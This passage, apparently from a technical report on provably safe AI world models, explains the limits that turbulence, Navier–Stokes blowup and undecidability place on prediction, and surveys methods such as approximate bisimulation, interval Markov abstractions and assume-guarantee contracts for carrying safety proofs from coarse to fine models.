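An eddy's turnover time is roughly how long it takes to rotate once. In fully developed turbulence, this time is proportional to the eddy's width to the power 2/3, so an eddy half as wide needs only 63 per cent of the time. Suppose a forecaster knows a flow perfectly except for the eddies below some width. The unknown eddies push on eddies twice as wide, which become unpredictable after about one turnover time of their own. Those then disturb the next size up, and so on. If the largest eddies have a turnover time of *T*,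 the error reaches them after at most:

*T* × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = *T* / (1 − 0.63) = 2.7*T*

The smallest eddies add so little time to the forecast horizon that the total stays finite however many sizes there are. A forecaster who knows every eddy wider than an eighth of the largest gets a horizon of 2.03 turnover times. Knowing eddies down to a thousandth of the largest extends it to 2.68, and no instrument can extend it beyond 2.70. For the atmosphere, Lorenz estimated a horizon of about an hour for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

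The argument requires small eddies to turn over faster than large ones. If eddies of every size took the same time, every term in the sum would be *T*, and finer data would keep extending the horizon. The largest weather systems come close to this case, which helps explain why forecasts have kept improving.

Real fluids also have a smallest eddy size, about half a millimetre in air near the ground, because viscosity smooths out anything smaller. An error too small to disturb these eddies grows at first as in ordinary chaos, so each tenfold reduction in the initial error again adds a fixed time to the forecast. But the smallest eddies turn over in about a fiftieth of a second, so that fixed time is only a fraction of a second. If it were half a second, one extra minute of forecast would require an initial error 10¹²⁰ times smaller.

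### Thermal noise in the atmosphere

Nobody could reach that accuracy, because the molecules of a fluid jostle at random. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) simulated the effect of this jostling in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*. Their values were typical of the lowest part of the atmosphere, with eddies up to a kilometre wide and speeds of about 3.4 metres per second. Relative to that motion, the thermal noise has a strength of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so it seems safe to leave it out of the equations.

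Such a flow has a Reynolds number of about 230 million, while full simulations reach only about 500. Bandak and colleagues therefore used a shell model, which represents all eddies of each size by a single complex number and lets neighbouring sizes exchange energy. They ran it many times from the same starting state, changing only the thermal noise.

The runs diverged first at the smallest scales, and the randomness then spread to larger eddies. Each time the elapsed time quadrupled, it reached eddies eight times as wide. Eddies wider than about 10 centimetres became fully random after 3.4 of their own turnover times, not far from the 2.7 in Lorenz's sum.

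| Eddy width | Time until thermal noise alone makes the eddy unpredictable |
|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 2 seconds |
| 1 metre | 10 seconds |
| 10 metres | 46 seconds |
| 100 metres | 3.6 minutes |
| 1 kilometre | 17 minutes |

These times don't depend on how strong the noise is. Bandak and colleagues estimate that the noise stops mattering only below a threshold of roughly e^(−√Re), where Re is the Reynolds number. For this flow that is about one part in 10⁶⁵⁰⁰, so removing nearly all the noise would not change the times.

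A shell model has no geometry, and the starting states already contained eddies of every size. It is still an open question whether real fluids behave this way, as Bandak and colleagues say. But Lorenz found a similar pattern with a different simplified model, which makes it less likely that the effect is an artefact of the shell model.

Suppose a drone's safety depends on whether a particular 10-metre gust will be in its path in five minutes. If the shell model is right, no world model can predict this, because thermal noise alone randomises such a gust in under a minute. The result does not rule out predicting the average drag on the drone over an hour.

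### Smooth flows that break down

For a fluid layer, the Navier–Stokes equations themselves used to be a further source of doubt, because nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite at some point (blowup). The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer.

An AI model at OpenAI proved in September 2026 that blowup can happen when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI published the proof with *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A computer checked the result in the proof language Lean, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) gives a shorter version. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on a limited region,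 and the total kinetic energy stays bounded, but the highest speed grows without limit as a set moment approaches.

Many mathematicians found this unsatisfying because the force was so contrived, as Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) proves that flows of this type don't blow up if the force is analytic in space, which is a stricter condition than smoothness. But on 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that blowup can happen with no force at all. They computed an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it, as Tao outlines in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This proof also has a Lean version.

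No real gas reaches infinite speed. In OpenAI's construction, the violent part of the flow keeps shrinking. A rough scaling estimate for air suggests that, less than a billionth of a second before the blowup, this part would be as narrow as the distance molecules travel between collisions, and the fluid equations no longer describe air at that size. Florian Schaefer, a researcher at New York University, makes the same general point in Kovac's *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, where he says the equations are an approximation with a "regime of validity". Justin Beroz, who runs a turbulence company, describes the effect on engineering as "not much".

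A verifier proving a safety guarantee can't assume that a fluid model which starts inside its domain of validity will stay there. For each device, it needs a separate argument that speeds and gradients will remain moderate for as long as the guarantee lasts. OpenAI's theorem doesn't show that any particular device is in danger. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover flows bounded by walls, such as those in pipes.

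Whether a useful bound exists can also depend on which disturbances the model allows. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, proved that every smooth flow has another flow near it that starts with the same velocity and blows up. For a fluid that starts at rest, the change in force can be arbitrarily small by measures of overall size, but not by measures that penalise sharp variation strongly enough. A sound model of such a fluid that allowed every force below some overall size would therefore have to include blowups. To exclude them, the modeller would also need to limit how sharply the force can vary from place to place.

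### Questions that no algorithm can answer

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Some physical systems can run any program, so certain questions about their behaviour are also undecidable.

*Undecidability of the spectral gap* (Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf, 2015) shows that no algorithm can determine for every material whether it has a spectral gap. The spectral gap is the energy needed to lift a material out of its lowest-energy state, and it strongly affects how the material behaves near absolute zero. The paper constructs quantum interactions between neighbouring particles on an infinite square grid so that the lowest-energy state contains a record of a program running. A number in the interactions encodes the program's input. Whether the material has a gap depends on whether the program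 stops, so an algorithm that could always tell whether there is a gap would solve Turing's halting problem.

A real sample is finite, so its gap is computable in principle, but extrapolating from small samples to large ones can be dangerous. A material of this kind can appear to have no gap in every sample up to some enormous size and then develop one, and no general formula gives the size at which it's safe to stop checking. The particles in the construction have a vast number of internal states and highly artificial interactions, so the theorem gives no reason to expect such behaviour from silicon or steel.

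James Watson, Emilio Onorati and Cubitt extended the result to coarse-graining in *Uncomputably complex renormalisation group flows* (2022). Renormalisation is repeated coarse-graining. A physicist replaces each block of particles with a single particle whose interactions are adjusted, then does the same to the new particles. In their example, a computer can carry out every step, but no algorithm can predict, for every starting material, where endless repetition leads. This is harder to predict than chaos because even exact knowledge of the starting point doesn't help. But a layered world model has only a few layers, so a modeller can carry out each step instead of predicting an infinite sequence.

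Fluids can also compute. *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (Cardona, Miranda, Peralta-Salas and Presas, 2021) describes a steady, frictionless flow in a specially curved space. The path of a particle drifting in this flow reproduces the steps of a universal computer, so no algorithm can decide for every starting point whether the particle will enter a certain region.

This computer stores its memory in the particle's exact position. Each extra bit requires about twice the precision, so in a container a metre wide, 32 bits already require precision down to the width of a molecule. Those 32 bits give only about four billion states, and an ordinary laptop could check them all. Random jostling would also scramble the last bits. Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas proved in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012) that adding even a little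 noise to a broad class of systems makes their long-run statistics computable. Noise can therefore remove this obstacle to predicting averages, even though the same noise prevents anyone from predicting individual eddies.

Digital computers are a more practical concern than exotic fluids, because engineers build them to resist noise. Their memory is finite, so questions about them are decidable in principle, but a gigabyte of memory has about 10 to the power 2.4 billion possible states. Any world model that includes a computer, such as the one running an AI system, may therefore have a part that is impossible to check exhaustively. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but a proof about one system may still be easy. Programmers do prove things about particular programs, usually ones they wrote with a proof in mind.

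### Exact coarse models of unpredictable systems

A coarse question can also be easy to answer when the detailed question is hard to answer. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed this for cellular automata in *Computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and a longer paper in 2006. Their automata are rows of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram had argued that some of these rules are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to find the result than to run every step.

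Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks and searched for a simpler automaton that would track the blocks exactly. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110, which can run any computer program from a suitable starting row.

Rule 146 shows how this is possible. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it becomes white. From most starting rows, the rule produces a pattern that looks random.

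Divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block "full" if all its cells are black. Checking the cases shows that three black cells in a row can only come from five in a row one step earlier, those five from seven, and those seven from nine. So after three steps, a block is full exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were full at the start. In the terms of the first section, this is an exact link, with no error at any horizon.

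However, the coarse model contains little information. Full blocks soon vanish from most random rows, and after that the model predicts only that there are none, while individual cells keep changing. That prediction would be ideal if the danger were a full block, but useless if it were a single black cell at a particular place. As with the scalding water in the tank, the coarse layer has to include the danger, so an engineer can't choose its variables for predictability alone.

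Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse model for 16 of the rules, and they couldn't tell whether none existed or their search was too small. Their success with the other rules doesn't necessarily carry over to physical systems, most of which have continuous states and no short list of rules to search.

### Do the replies to the chaos objection work?

Dalrymple and colleagues answered the chaos objection by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty. In its revised thesis, ARIA makes this concrete by asking for a limit on the probability of harm that holds for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, so nobody has to know which one is true.

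This form suits chaotic systems, but it can't recover details that chaos has made unpredictable. Within a few minutes, the drone's 10-metre gust could be anywhere in the sky. A model that represents this uncertainty correctly has to treat the gust as a random draw from all the gusts that such weather produces. The guarantee is useful if the drone can survive nearly all of them, but if its safety depends on avoiding the gust, including the uncertainty only shows that safety can't be guaranteed.

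The reply therefore depends on bounding the statistics of a flow instead of its path. In Bandak and colleagues' shell-model simulations, two different kinds of thermal noise led to the same spread of outcomes. This suggests that a model could get the statistics right without modeling the molecules accurately, but it doesn't prove a bound.

Proven bounds on averages exist for some turbulent flows. In 1992 Charles Doering and Peter Constantin studied a fluid between two plates a distance *h* apart, with one plate sliding past the other at speed *U*. They proved that once the flow is fast enough to be turbulent, the average rate at which a kilogram of fluid turns motion into heat can't exceed about 0.09 × *U*³/*h*. The proof doesn't rely on a closure or a simulation, and it holds however complicated the eddies become. The bound is loose, because measured rates are far lower.

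Averages are also a poor guide to rare events, which are usually what matters for safety. Suppose an engineer knows only that the root-mean-square gust speed is 3.4 metres per second and wants less than a one in ten thousand chance of a gust beyond the drone's limit. A gust 100 times as fast has 10,000 times the energy per kilogram, so gusts of that speed could occur up to one time in ten thousand and still be consistent with the average. The drone would therefore have to withstand 340 metres per second, roughly the speed of sound. Real gusts are far slower, but to justify a lower limit the engineer needs the shape of the distribution, which usually comes from measurements that may not hold in new conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that people should assume conditions will shift, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

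Another approach is to prove an invariant, a property that stays true whatever the details of the system's behaviour. Take a double pendulum with two 1-kilogram weights on light 1-metre rods, held out horizontally and then released. Its motion is chaotic, so nobody can predict its position for long. But it starts with 29 joules more than its lowest possible energy, so neither weight can ever move faster than 7.7 metres per second. Friction only lowers that limit. A guard rail built for this speed will be strong enough however long the pendulum swings. The water tank's safety proof relied on the heater's limited power in the same way.

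Invariants work less well when energy can concentrate or when the system stores a lot of it. In OpenAI's blowup, the total kinetic energy stays bounded but moves into an ever smaller region. If the same energy fits into a region a hundredth as wide, the speed can be a thousand times higher. A car with 50 litres of petrol carries about 1.7 billion joules. Conservation of energy rules out very little that an AI driver might do with that energy, so a safety proof has to rely on a more specific constraint, such as a speed limiter.

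Designers can also avoid unpredictable systems, as they do with computer chips. Molecules jostle in a chip just as they do in air, but each circuit pulls its voltage back towards one of two levels, so small disturbances fade instead of growing. However, a chip that can reliably run any program can be as hard to predict as the program it runs. Rules for safety-critical software reduce this problem by restricting the programs, for instance by requiring a fixed upper limit on how many times each loop can repeat.

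ARIA's criterion that sensitivity to initial conditions shouldn't dominate early applications similarly restricts the choice of tasks. The candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, planning clinical trials and directing mobile-phone signals. Whether a task meets the criterion depends on which quantity is being predicted and how far ahead. The gusts at one wind turbine become unpredictable within a minute or so, but a grid operator needs the total output of many turbines. If 100 turbines each vary by 20 per cent independently, their total varies by only 2 per cent. If a storm front reaches them all in the same hour, their variations are no longer independent, and the percentage error in the total can be as large as that for a single turbine.

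## Which methods carry a proof from a coarse model to a finer one?

An engineer who has proved that a coarse model stays safe, and has proved a limit on its error, still needs a theorem about the finer model. Control theorists and computer scientists have developed several ways to get one. Approximate bisimulation works well for stable systems. Finite abstraction also handles randomness, but the computation it requires grows very fast with the number of variables. Contracts let people prove properties of one layer at a time.

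### Bounding the gap for all time

In computer science, two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step the other takes, with identical outputs at every moment. A safety proof about one then holds for the other. Physical models almost never agree exactly, so Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, used approximate bisimulation, which only requires the outputs to start and stay within some distance *e* of each other.

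To prove that they do, one looks for a bisimulation function *V*, which assigns a number to each pair of a fine state and a coarse state. It must meet two conditions:

- *V* is never smaller than the distance between the two outputs.
- Whenever either system takes a step, the other can take a step after which *V* is no larger than before.

If *V* starts at *e*, the outputs are never more than *e* apart. So if the coarse model's output always stays further than *e* from anything unsafe, the finer system is safe too.

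The water tank with the slower stirrer has such a function. With the heater off, its equations were:

d*A*/d*t* = −0.001*A* − 0.0005*D*

d*D*/d*t* = −0.002*A* − 0.101*D*

Here *A* is the average temperature above the room's, and *D* is the top half's temperature minus the bottom half's. The coarse model ignores *D* and predicts an average *B* that follows d*B*/d*t* = −0.001*B*. One function that works is:

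*V* = |*A* − *B*| + 0.005|*D*| + 0.01|*A*|

The first term is the gap itself, so *V* is never smaller than the gap. The equations limit how fast each term can change:

| Term of *V* | Most it can gain per minute | What it loses per minute |
|---|---|---|
| \|*A* − *B*\| | 0.0005\|*D*\| | 0.001\|*A* − *B*\| |
| 0.005\|*D*\| | 0.00001\|*A*\| | 0.000505\|*D*\| |
| 0.01\|*A*\| | 0.000005\|*D*\| | 0.00001\|*A*\| |

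The possible gains in |*D*| and |*A*| exactly match the losses, so *V* never grows. If the water starts at 60 °C throughout in a room at 20 °C, then *A* and *B* are 40, *D* is zero and *V* is 0.4, so the coarse prediction is never off by more than 0.4 degrees, however long it runs. The largest actual error is about 0.15 degrees. If the top half starts at 80 °C and the bottom at 40 °C, the limit is 0.6 degrees.

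Suppose the average must stay above 50 °C for four hours. The coarse model predicts 51.5 °C at the end, so the true average is at least 51.1 °C and the requirement holds. If the average had to stay above 51.2 °C, the proof would fail even though the tank would meet the requirement. The engineer would then need a tighter function or a more detailed coarse model.

For linear systems like this one, a computer can find a suitable function by solving a standard matrix equation. There is no general method for nonlinear systems. If several layers share the same kind of output, their distances add.

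### Why stability is needed

In the reacting liquid described earlier, a gap of 1 degree grows by 1 per cent every minute. A bisimulation function must be at least as large as every later gap, but the gap grows without limit, so no finite bisimulation function exists.

*A composition theorem for bisimulation functions* (2013) relates bisimulation functions to incremental input-to-state stability, which means that similar starting states and similar inputs lead to similar paths. For systems with this property, an algorithm can build a model with finitely many states that stays within any chosen distance of the original, according to *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016).

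The method can still work for an unstable system if the coarse model copies the unstable part exactly. Girard and Pappas's largest example was a linear system with 100 variables and six unstable directions. They built one coarse model with only those six directions and another that added the four stable directions that fade most slowly. The six-variable model took less than a second to analyse, but its error limit was too large to prove safety. Analysing the ten-variable model took about four seconds and was enough to prove safety. Analysing the full system took 51 seconds on the same computer, a 700 MHz Pentium 3.

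This worked because the equations were known exactly. If the coarse model's growth rate in an unstable direction had been even slightly wrong, the two paths would have separated exponentially. The technique therefore suits coarse models derived from a finer model better than those fitted to measurements.

Girard and Pappas conclude that "robustness simplifies verification". The further a system stays from unsafe states, the larger the error a proof can tolerate and the simpler the coarse model can be.

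*Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) extends the method to networks of random systems, with an error limit that doesn't grow over time. The limit applies to an average gap, so individual runs can exceed it. If the root-mean-square gap is at most 0.1 degrees, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that the gap exceeds 1 degree at any given moment, but it may still do so at some point over a month.

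### Dividing the states into cells

Finite abstraction builds the coarse model directly from the finer one. A Markov decision process is a Markov chain in which an agent chooses an action at each step. In an interval Markov decision process, each transition has lower and upper limits on its probability instead of a single value.

*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) describes the standard construction. The modeller divides the region of interest into cells. For each action and pair of cells, the modeller then computes the smallest and largest probability of landing in the second cell, over all starting points in the first.

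In an invented example, the temperature of a heated tank varies at random. Water at 69.9 °C is more likely to overheat in the next minute than water at 65.1 °C. Both are in the model's "warm" cell, so the model needs a range of probabilities for overheating from that cell.

| From | To cool | To warm | To overheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool (below 65 °C) | 80–90% | 10–20% | 0% |
| Warm (65–70 °C) | 40–60% | 37–59% | 1–3% |

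To find the highest possible risk, the computer works backwards from the last minute and picks the worst permitted probabilities at every step. With one minute left, a warm tank has at most a 3 per cent chance of overheating and a cool one has none. With two minutes left, a warm tank has at worst a 3 per cent chance of overheating at once and a 57 per cent chance of staying warm, so its risk is 3 + 0.57 × 3 = 4.7 per cent. A cool tank has at worst a 20 per cent chance of becoming warm, so its risk is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 per cent. With three minutes left, a cool tank's risk is at most 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 4.7, or about 1.4 per cent. The same calculation with the most favourable probabilities gives 0.2 per cent.

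The true risk must lie between these two numbers. Mathiesen and colleagues prove this for their version of the method, and *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) proves it for two others. The coarse model is a sound abstraction as defined in the first section, except that it allows a set of probabilities where the label layer allowed a set of outcomes. The world models of Dalrymple and colleagues also use sets of probabilities to represent Knightian uncertainty.

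The range tends to be wider than necessary because the calculation can use different probabilities from the same cell at every step, as though the water were always at the most dangerous temperature in its cell. Smaller cells reduce this effect. *StocHy* (2019), which presents a software tool for such calculations, notes that exact verification of systems that mix continuous, discrete and random behaviour is in general undecidable. A computer can still find valid limits, but they may never become tight enough to settle the question.

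### How many cells does it take?

An older version of the method gives each transition a single probability and adds a separate allowance for error. The modeller picks one representative point in each cell and treats the whole cell as if it behaved like that point. Soudjani and Abate give a limit on the resulting error in *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures for the Abstraction and the Verification*, which they credit to earlier work by Abate and others:

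error in the probability of staying safe ≤ *N* × *h* × *v* × δ

*N* is the number of steps, *v* is the volume of the safe region and δ is the largest distance between two points in the same cell. The constant *h* limits how quickly the probability density of the next state changes as the present state changes.

Two points in the same cell are at most δ apart, so their densities differ by at most *h*δ at any possible next state. Integrating over the safe region gives a difference of at most *hv*δ. This bounds the coarse model's error at each step, and adding the bounds for *N* steps gives the formula. The error grows linearly with time, not exponentially, for the same reason as in the simulation lemma.

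If *h* and *v* are both 1 and the engineer wants an error of at most 0.001 over 100 steps, δ must be 0.00001. With three variables, there are 10¹⁵ cells of that width, and a full table of the transitions between them has 10³⁰ entries. Strictly, δ is a cell's diagonal, which is longer than its side, so the number of cells is about five times higher. Each further variable multiplies the number of cells by at least 100,000.

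Setting *h* to 1 is also optimistic. If the state drifts at random with a standard deviation of a tenth of the region's width in each direction, *h* is about 385 in three dimensions, which multiplies the number of cells by 57 million. Less noise makes *h* larger still, so the formula gives the largest cell counts for nearly predictable systems, which engineers would usually find easiest to reason about.

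Soudjani and Abate applied several versions of the limit to a model of gene regulation with three variables, over ten steps and with only 64 cells. The simplest version limited the error in a probability to 7,095, and the tightest limited it to 13.5 after 18 hours of computation. Neither limit is useful, because a probability can't exceed 1. Switching to 41 cells that were closer to cubes reduced the simplest version's limit to 864.

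Their main improvement was an adaptive grid. The algorithm starts with a few large cells, estimates the error from each, splits the worst and repeats until the total error is below a chosen limit. *FAUST²* (Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014) turned this into a tool that generates the grid after the user enters the largest acceptable error. In tests with two to four variables, adaptive grids always needed fewer cells than uniform ones for the same error. But in the tests with six variables, the error limit was set at 0.3 or more over ten steps, which is far too large for a safety claim.

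### The largest systems so far

Intervals usually give much tighter bounds than a separate error allowance. Mathiesen and colleagues compared their interval method with SySCoRe, a tool that uses such an allowance, on a parking task with two variables and 100 steps. With 2,500 cells, the average gap between the upper and lower probabilities was 0.02, while SySCoRe's average error was 0.27. With 360,000 cells, the gap fell to 0.0014, but storing the model took 59 gigabytes, about 500 times as much as SySCoRe needed.

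Memory is usually the first thing to run out, because an ordinary interval model stores two numbers for every pair of cells. Mathiesen and colleagues reduced the memory needed for systems in which independent noise affects each variable. Their largest test had seven variables with eight intervals each, or 2,097,152 cells. For each starting cell, they stored limits for only 7 × 8 = 56 intervals instead of two million cells. The model took 2.3 gigabytes, compared with about 70 terabytes for an older tool, and the calculation took just under four hours.

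Results varied widely between test systems. Each probability in the table is the chance of staying safe or reaching a target safely, averaged over starting cells.

| Test system | Variables | Cells | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 2 | 1,600 | 98% | 100% |
| Building automation | 4 | 1,225 | 26% | 99.7% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 192,000 | 0.4% | 77% |
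| Linear test system | 7 | 2,097,152 | 95% | 100% |

The seven-variable result is impressive, but the system was linear, had no control inputs and ran for only ten steps. The pole on a cart, a standard student exercise, was much harder despite having only four variables. A neural network modeled its motion, and the resulting bounds give almost no information about whether the pole stays up.

In the parking task, the gap shrank roughly in proportion to the width of the cells. If the same held for the seven-variable system, shrinking the gap tenfold would take ten million times as many cells. A gap of one in ten thousand, the limit on harm in Dalrymple's sample specification, would take about 10²⁵ cells.

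Some of the looseness comes from the intervals themselves. Suppose a gust has a 20 per cent chance of pushing a drone into one of two neighbouring cells, and which one depends on the drone's exact position. An interval model gives each cell a probability of 0 to 20 per cent, so it allows both to be 20 per cent at once, which counts the gust twice. *Beyond Interval MDPs* avoids this by also recording the total probability for the pair. This gives tighter limits but often needs more memory, and the paper's tests went up to only four variables.

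Building a finite abstraction also normally requires accurate knowledge of the finer model, according to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026). In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) estimate the intervals from recorded transitions instead. Compared with an earlier method given the same data, their method raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points and used up to 23 times less memory. The largest of their five test systems was a robot model with four variables.

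This data-based method is attractive for a layered world model because the data could come from the physical system itself. But the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level, and it requires independent noise and a known limit on how much the next state can change when the present one changes. Data alone can't establish that limit, because the system may respond sharply somewhere between the recorded points.

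A better choice of grid can't stop the number of cells needed from growing exponentially with the number of variables. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) treats an abstraction as a compression of a system's paths and applies the theory of lossy compression. For systems without randomness or control, it proves a lower limit on the average squared error of any abstraction with a given number of cells. With *m* variables, this limit is proportional to the number of cells to the power −2/*m*. Making the corresponding limit on root-mean-square error ten times smaller therefore takes 10ᵐ times as many cells.

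That result concerns average accuracy over all starting points, but a safety proof may need accuracy only near the dangerous states. The controller's three labels represented the tank's temperature very poorly, yet they were enough to prove that the temperature never reached "alarm".

### Promises between layers

Compositional methods divide a system into parts and prove something about each, usually with an assume-guarantee contract (*A*, *G*). Under the definition in *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), a component meets the contract if it satisfies the guarantee *G* whenever its inputs satisfy the assumption *A*.

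The heated tank could have three contracts:

| Layer | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Stirrer | The motor gets at least 200 volts | The two halves stay within 2 degrees of each other |
| Average temperature | The two halves stay within 2 degrees of each other | The predicted average is within 1 degree of the true one |
| Controller | The predicted average is within 1 degree of the true one | The true average never exceeds 70 °C |

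The controller checks the prediction every minute and cuts the heater's power at 68 °C. The heater can add at most half a degree between checks, so the prediction never exceeds 68.5 °C and the true average never exceeds 69.5 °C. Each proof guarantees what the next one assumes, so together the three proofs show that the tank stays below 70 °C as long as the motor gets 200 volts, without anyone having to analyse the swirling water and the controller in one model.

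*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives general rules for combining and refining contracts. The combined system delivers all the guarantees of its parts and assumes only what the parts don't already provide for one another. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. The other proofs therefore still hold if an engineer replaces the stirrer with one that keeps the halves within 1 degree at 180 volts.

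Contracts between layers often have to connect different time scales. A robot's planner may choose a new target once a second while its motor controller acts a thousand times a second. The contract must guarantee what happens between the planner's decisions as well as at the moments when the planner observes the system. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026), which develops contracts for a high and a low control layer, identifies these interface conditions as the main challenge.

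Contracts can also be circular. Suppose the stirrer is guaranteed to work only while the water is below 70 °C, and the water is guaranteed to stay below 70 °C only while the stirrer works. Both contracts still hold if the stirrer fails and the water reaches 70 °C at the same time. A valid proof has to proceed in time order, showing that both conditions hold at the start and that, if both have held so far, each also holds at the next step.

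*Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) gives an algorithm for choosing the guarantees between two connected parts. The algorithm calculates how much disturbance each part can tolerate while meeting its specification, and adjusts the specifications until each part's guarantee is within what the other can tolerate. If the algorithm stops, the two contracts are compatible.

### When a promise is only approximately kept

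In ordinary logic, a broken assumption voids the guarantee entirely. If the two halves of the tank drift 2.2 degrees apart, the contract for the average temperature no longer guarantees anything, even though very little has changed physically.

A better contract states how the guarantee weakens as the assumption fails. When the halves are 2.2 degrees apart, the top half is up to 1.1 degrees from the average, and the one-step error rises from 0.001 to 0.0011 degrees. The prediction is then within 1.1 degrees of the true average, and the water stays below 69.6 °C. The proof that it stays below 70 °C still holds until the halves are 3 degrees apart.

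*Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) relaxes approximate bisimulation by letting the inputs to two matched systems differ by a stated amount, where Girard and Pappas required them to be identical. A component can therefore receive an imperfect signal from its neighbour and still have a bounded error.

Lapses can also worsen each other, as the errors of two layers did earlier, but the added error shrinks with each round if the two effects multiply to less than 1. Suppose each extra degree of difference between the halves makes the tank 0.5 degrees hotter, and each extra degree of heat slows the motor enough to widen the difference by 0.4 degrees. A 1-degree lapse by the stirrer then adds a further 0.2 degrees to the difference, then 0.04 and so on, for a total of 1.25 degrees. Nazeri and colleagues list such "small-gain" conditions among the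 established ways to justify combining guarantees.

Promises may also fail at random. If each of 25 components has at most a 1 per cent chance of breaking its promise on a given day, the chance that at least one does is at most 25 per cent, whether or not the failures are related. To limit the total to at most one in ten thousand, each component's chance would have to be at most four in a million. Dividing a system into more parts makes each proof easier but usually requires each promise to be more reliable.

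As an agent keeps learning, its behaviour changes and it visits states that earlier error estimates may not cover. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls an abstraction "a continuously maintained contract" between the learned model and the real environment. Delgrange proposes updating the estimates as new data arrive, which relies on checks during operation.

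### Does a loose bound fail safely?

A critic of Dalrymple's plans argued that no useful world model could be small enough to check exhaustively. The verifier would have to either leave out some states and actions or coarse-grain them and depend on the quality of the coarse-graining.

Dalrymple agreed that verifying real systems requires coarse-graining, expected AI to learn most of the coarse models, and acknowledged that tighter bounds take more computing time. But he argued that a finite calculation can give a sound bound on a probability even for a model with infinitely many states. If the bound is too loose to show that an AI system is safe, people don't deploy the system, so the project fails to produce anything useful but doesn't cause a catastrophe.

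Interval models are sound if the computer calculates the intervals correctly, because the true probability then lies between the limits however coarse the grid is. Poor coarse-graining makes the answer less informative but not false. For example, a single cell covering everything gives limits of 0 and 1, which are correct but uninformative. By contrast, a learned model supported only by tests can give a confident answer that is wrong.

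Dalrymple is right that a loose bound doesn't by itself get an unsafe system approved, but someone has to enforce the decision not to deploy it. A company that has spent years on a system may relax the specification or narrow the model until the proof succeeds. Competitors may deploy systems with no proof at all, in which case rejecting the first system protects nobody. Ammann's 2026 thesis dropped the aim of an international consensus on gatekeepers, which makes this more likely. Rejection can also do harm, for instance if the AI system would have replaced a more dangerous way of running a power grid.

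Poor scaling could limit how often the approach produces a usable answer. A model with 100 variables, each divided into eight intervals, has about 10⁹⁰ cells. Dalrymple doesn't expect existing methods to scale well either. He expects AI to search for proofs that combine many kinds of argument, and thinks the hard part is creating a framework for building world models from parts, which he wanted to work on first.

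The arithmetic explains his emphasis on composition. If the same 100 variables could be split into 25 groups of four, the groups would need only about 100,000 cells in total. But Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer point out that compositional methods don't solve the scaling problem within each part, and some of the four-variable systems in the table had gaps of more than 70 percentage points. A compositional framework would also help only where the interactions between parts can be described by guarantees simple enough to state and prove. That seems realistic for a car's brakes, but much less clear for the air behind a wing, where eddies of every size affect one another.

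Other proofs need no grid. A stochastic barrier function assigns a number to every state. The number is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average never increases from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the function's value at the start. For example, a gambler who starts with £1, places only fair bets and can't borrow has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching £100. The barrier function is the gambler's money divided by 100, and the proof covers every betting strategy and any length of time.

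Barrier functions could serve as certificates in Dalrymple's plan. Mathiesen and colleagues note that they tend to give looser limits than grids. The program that checks the certificate also has to confirm that the condition on the average holds for every state, which can be hard for a system with many variables.

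## How small must the error be for a safety guarantee?

How small an error bound must be depends on the safety claim. An error of several per cent may be harmless in a claim about a temperature or a distance, but an error far too small to notice in ordinary use can make useless a proof that a fatal accident will happen less than once in a billion hours.

### Margins for physical quantities

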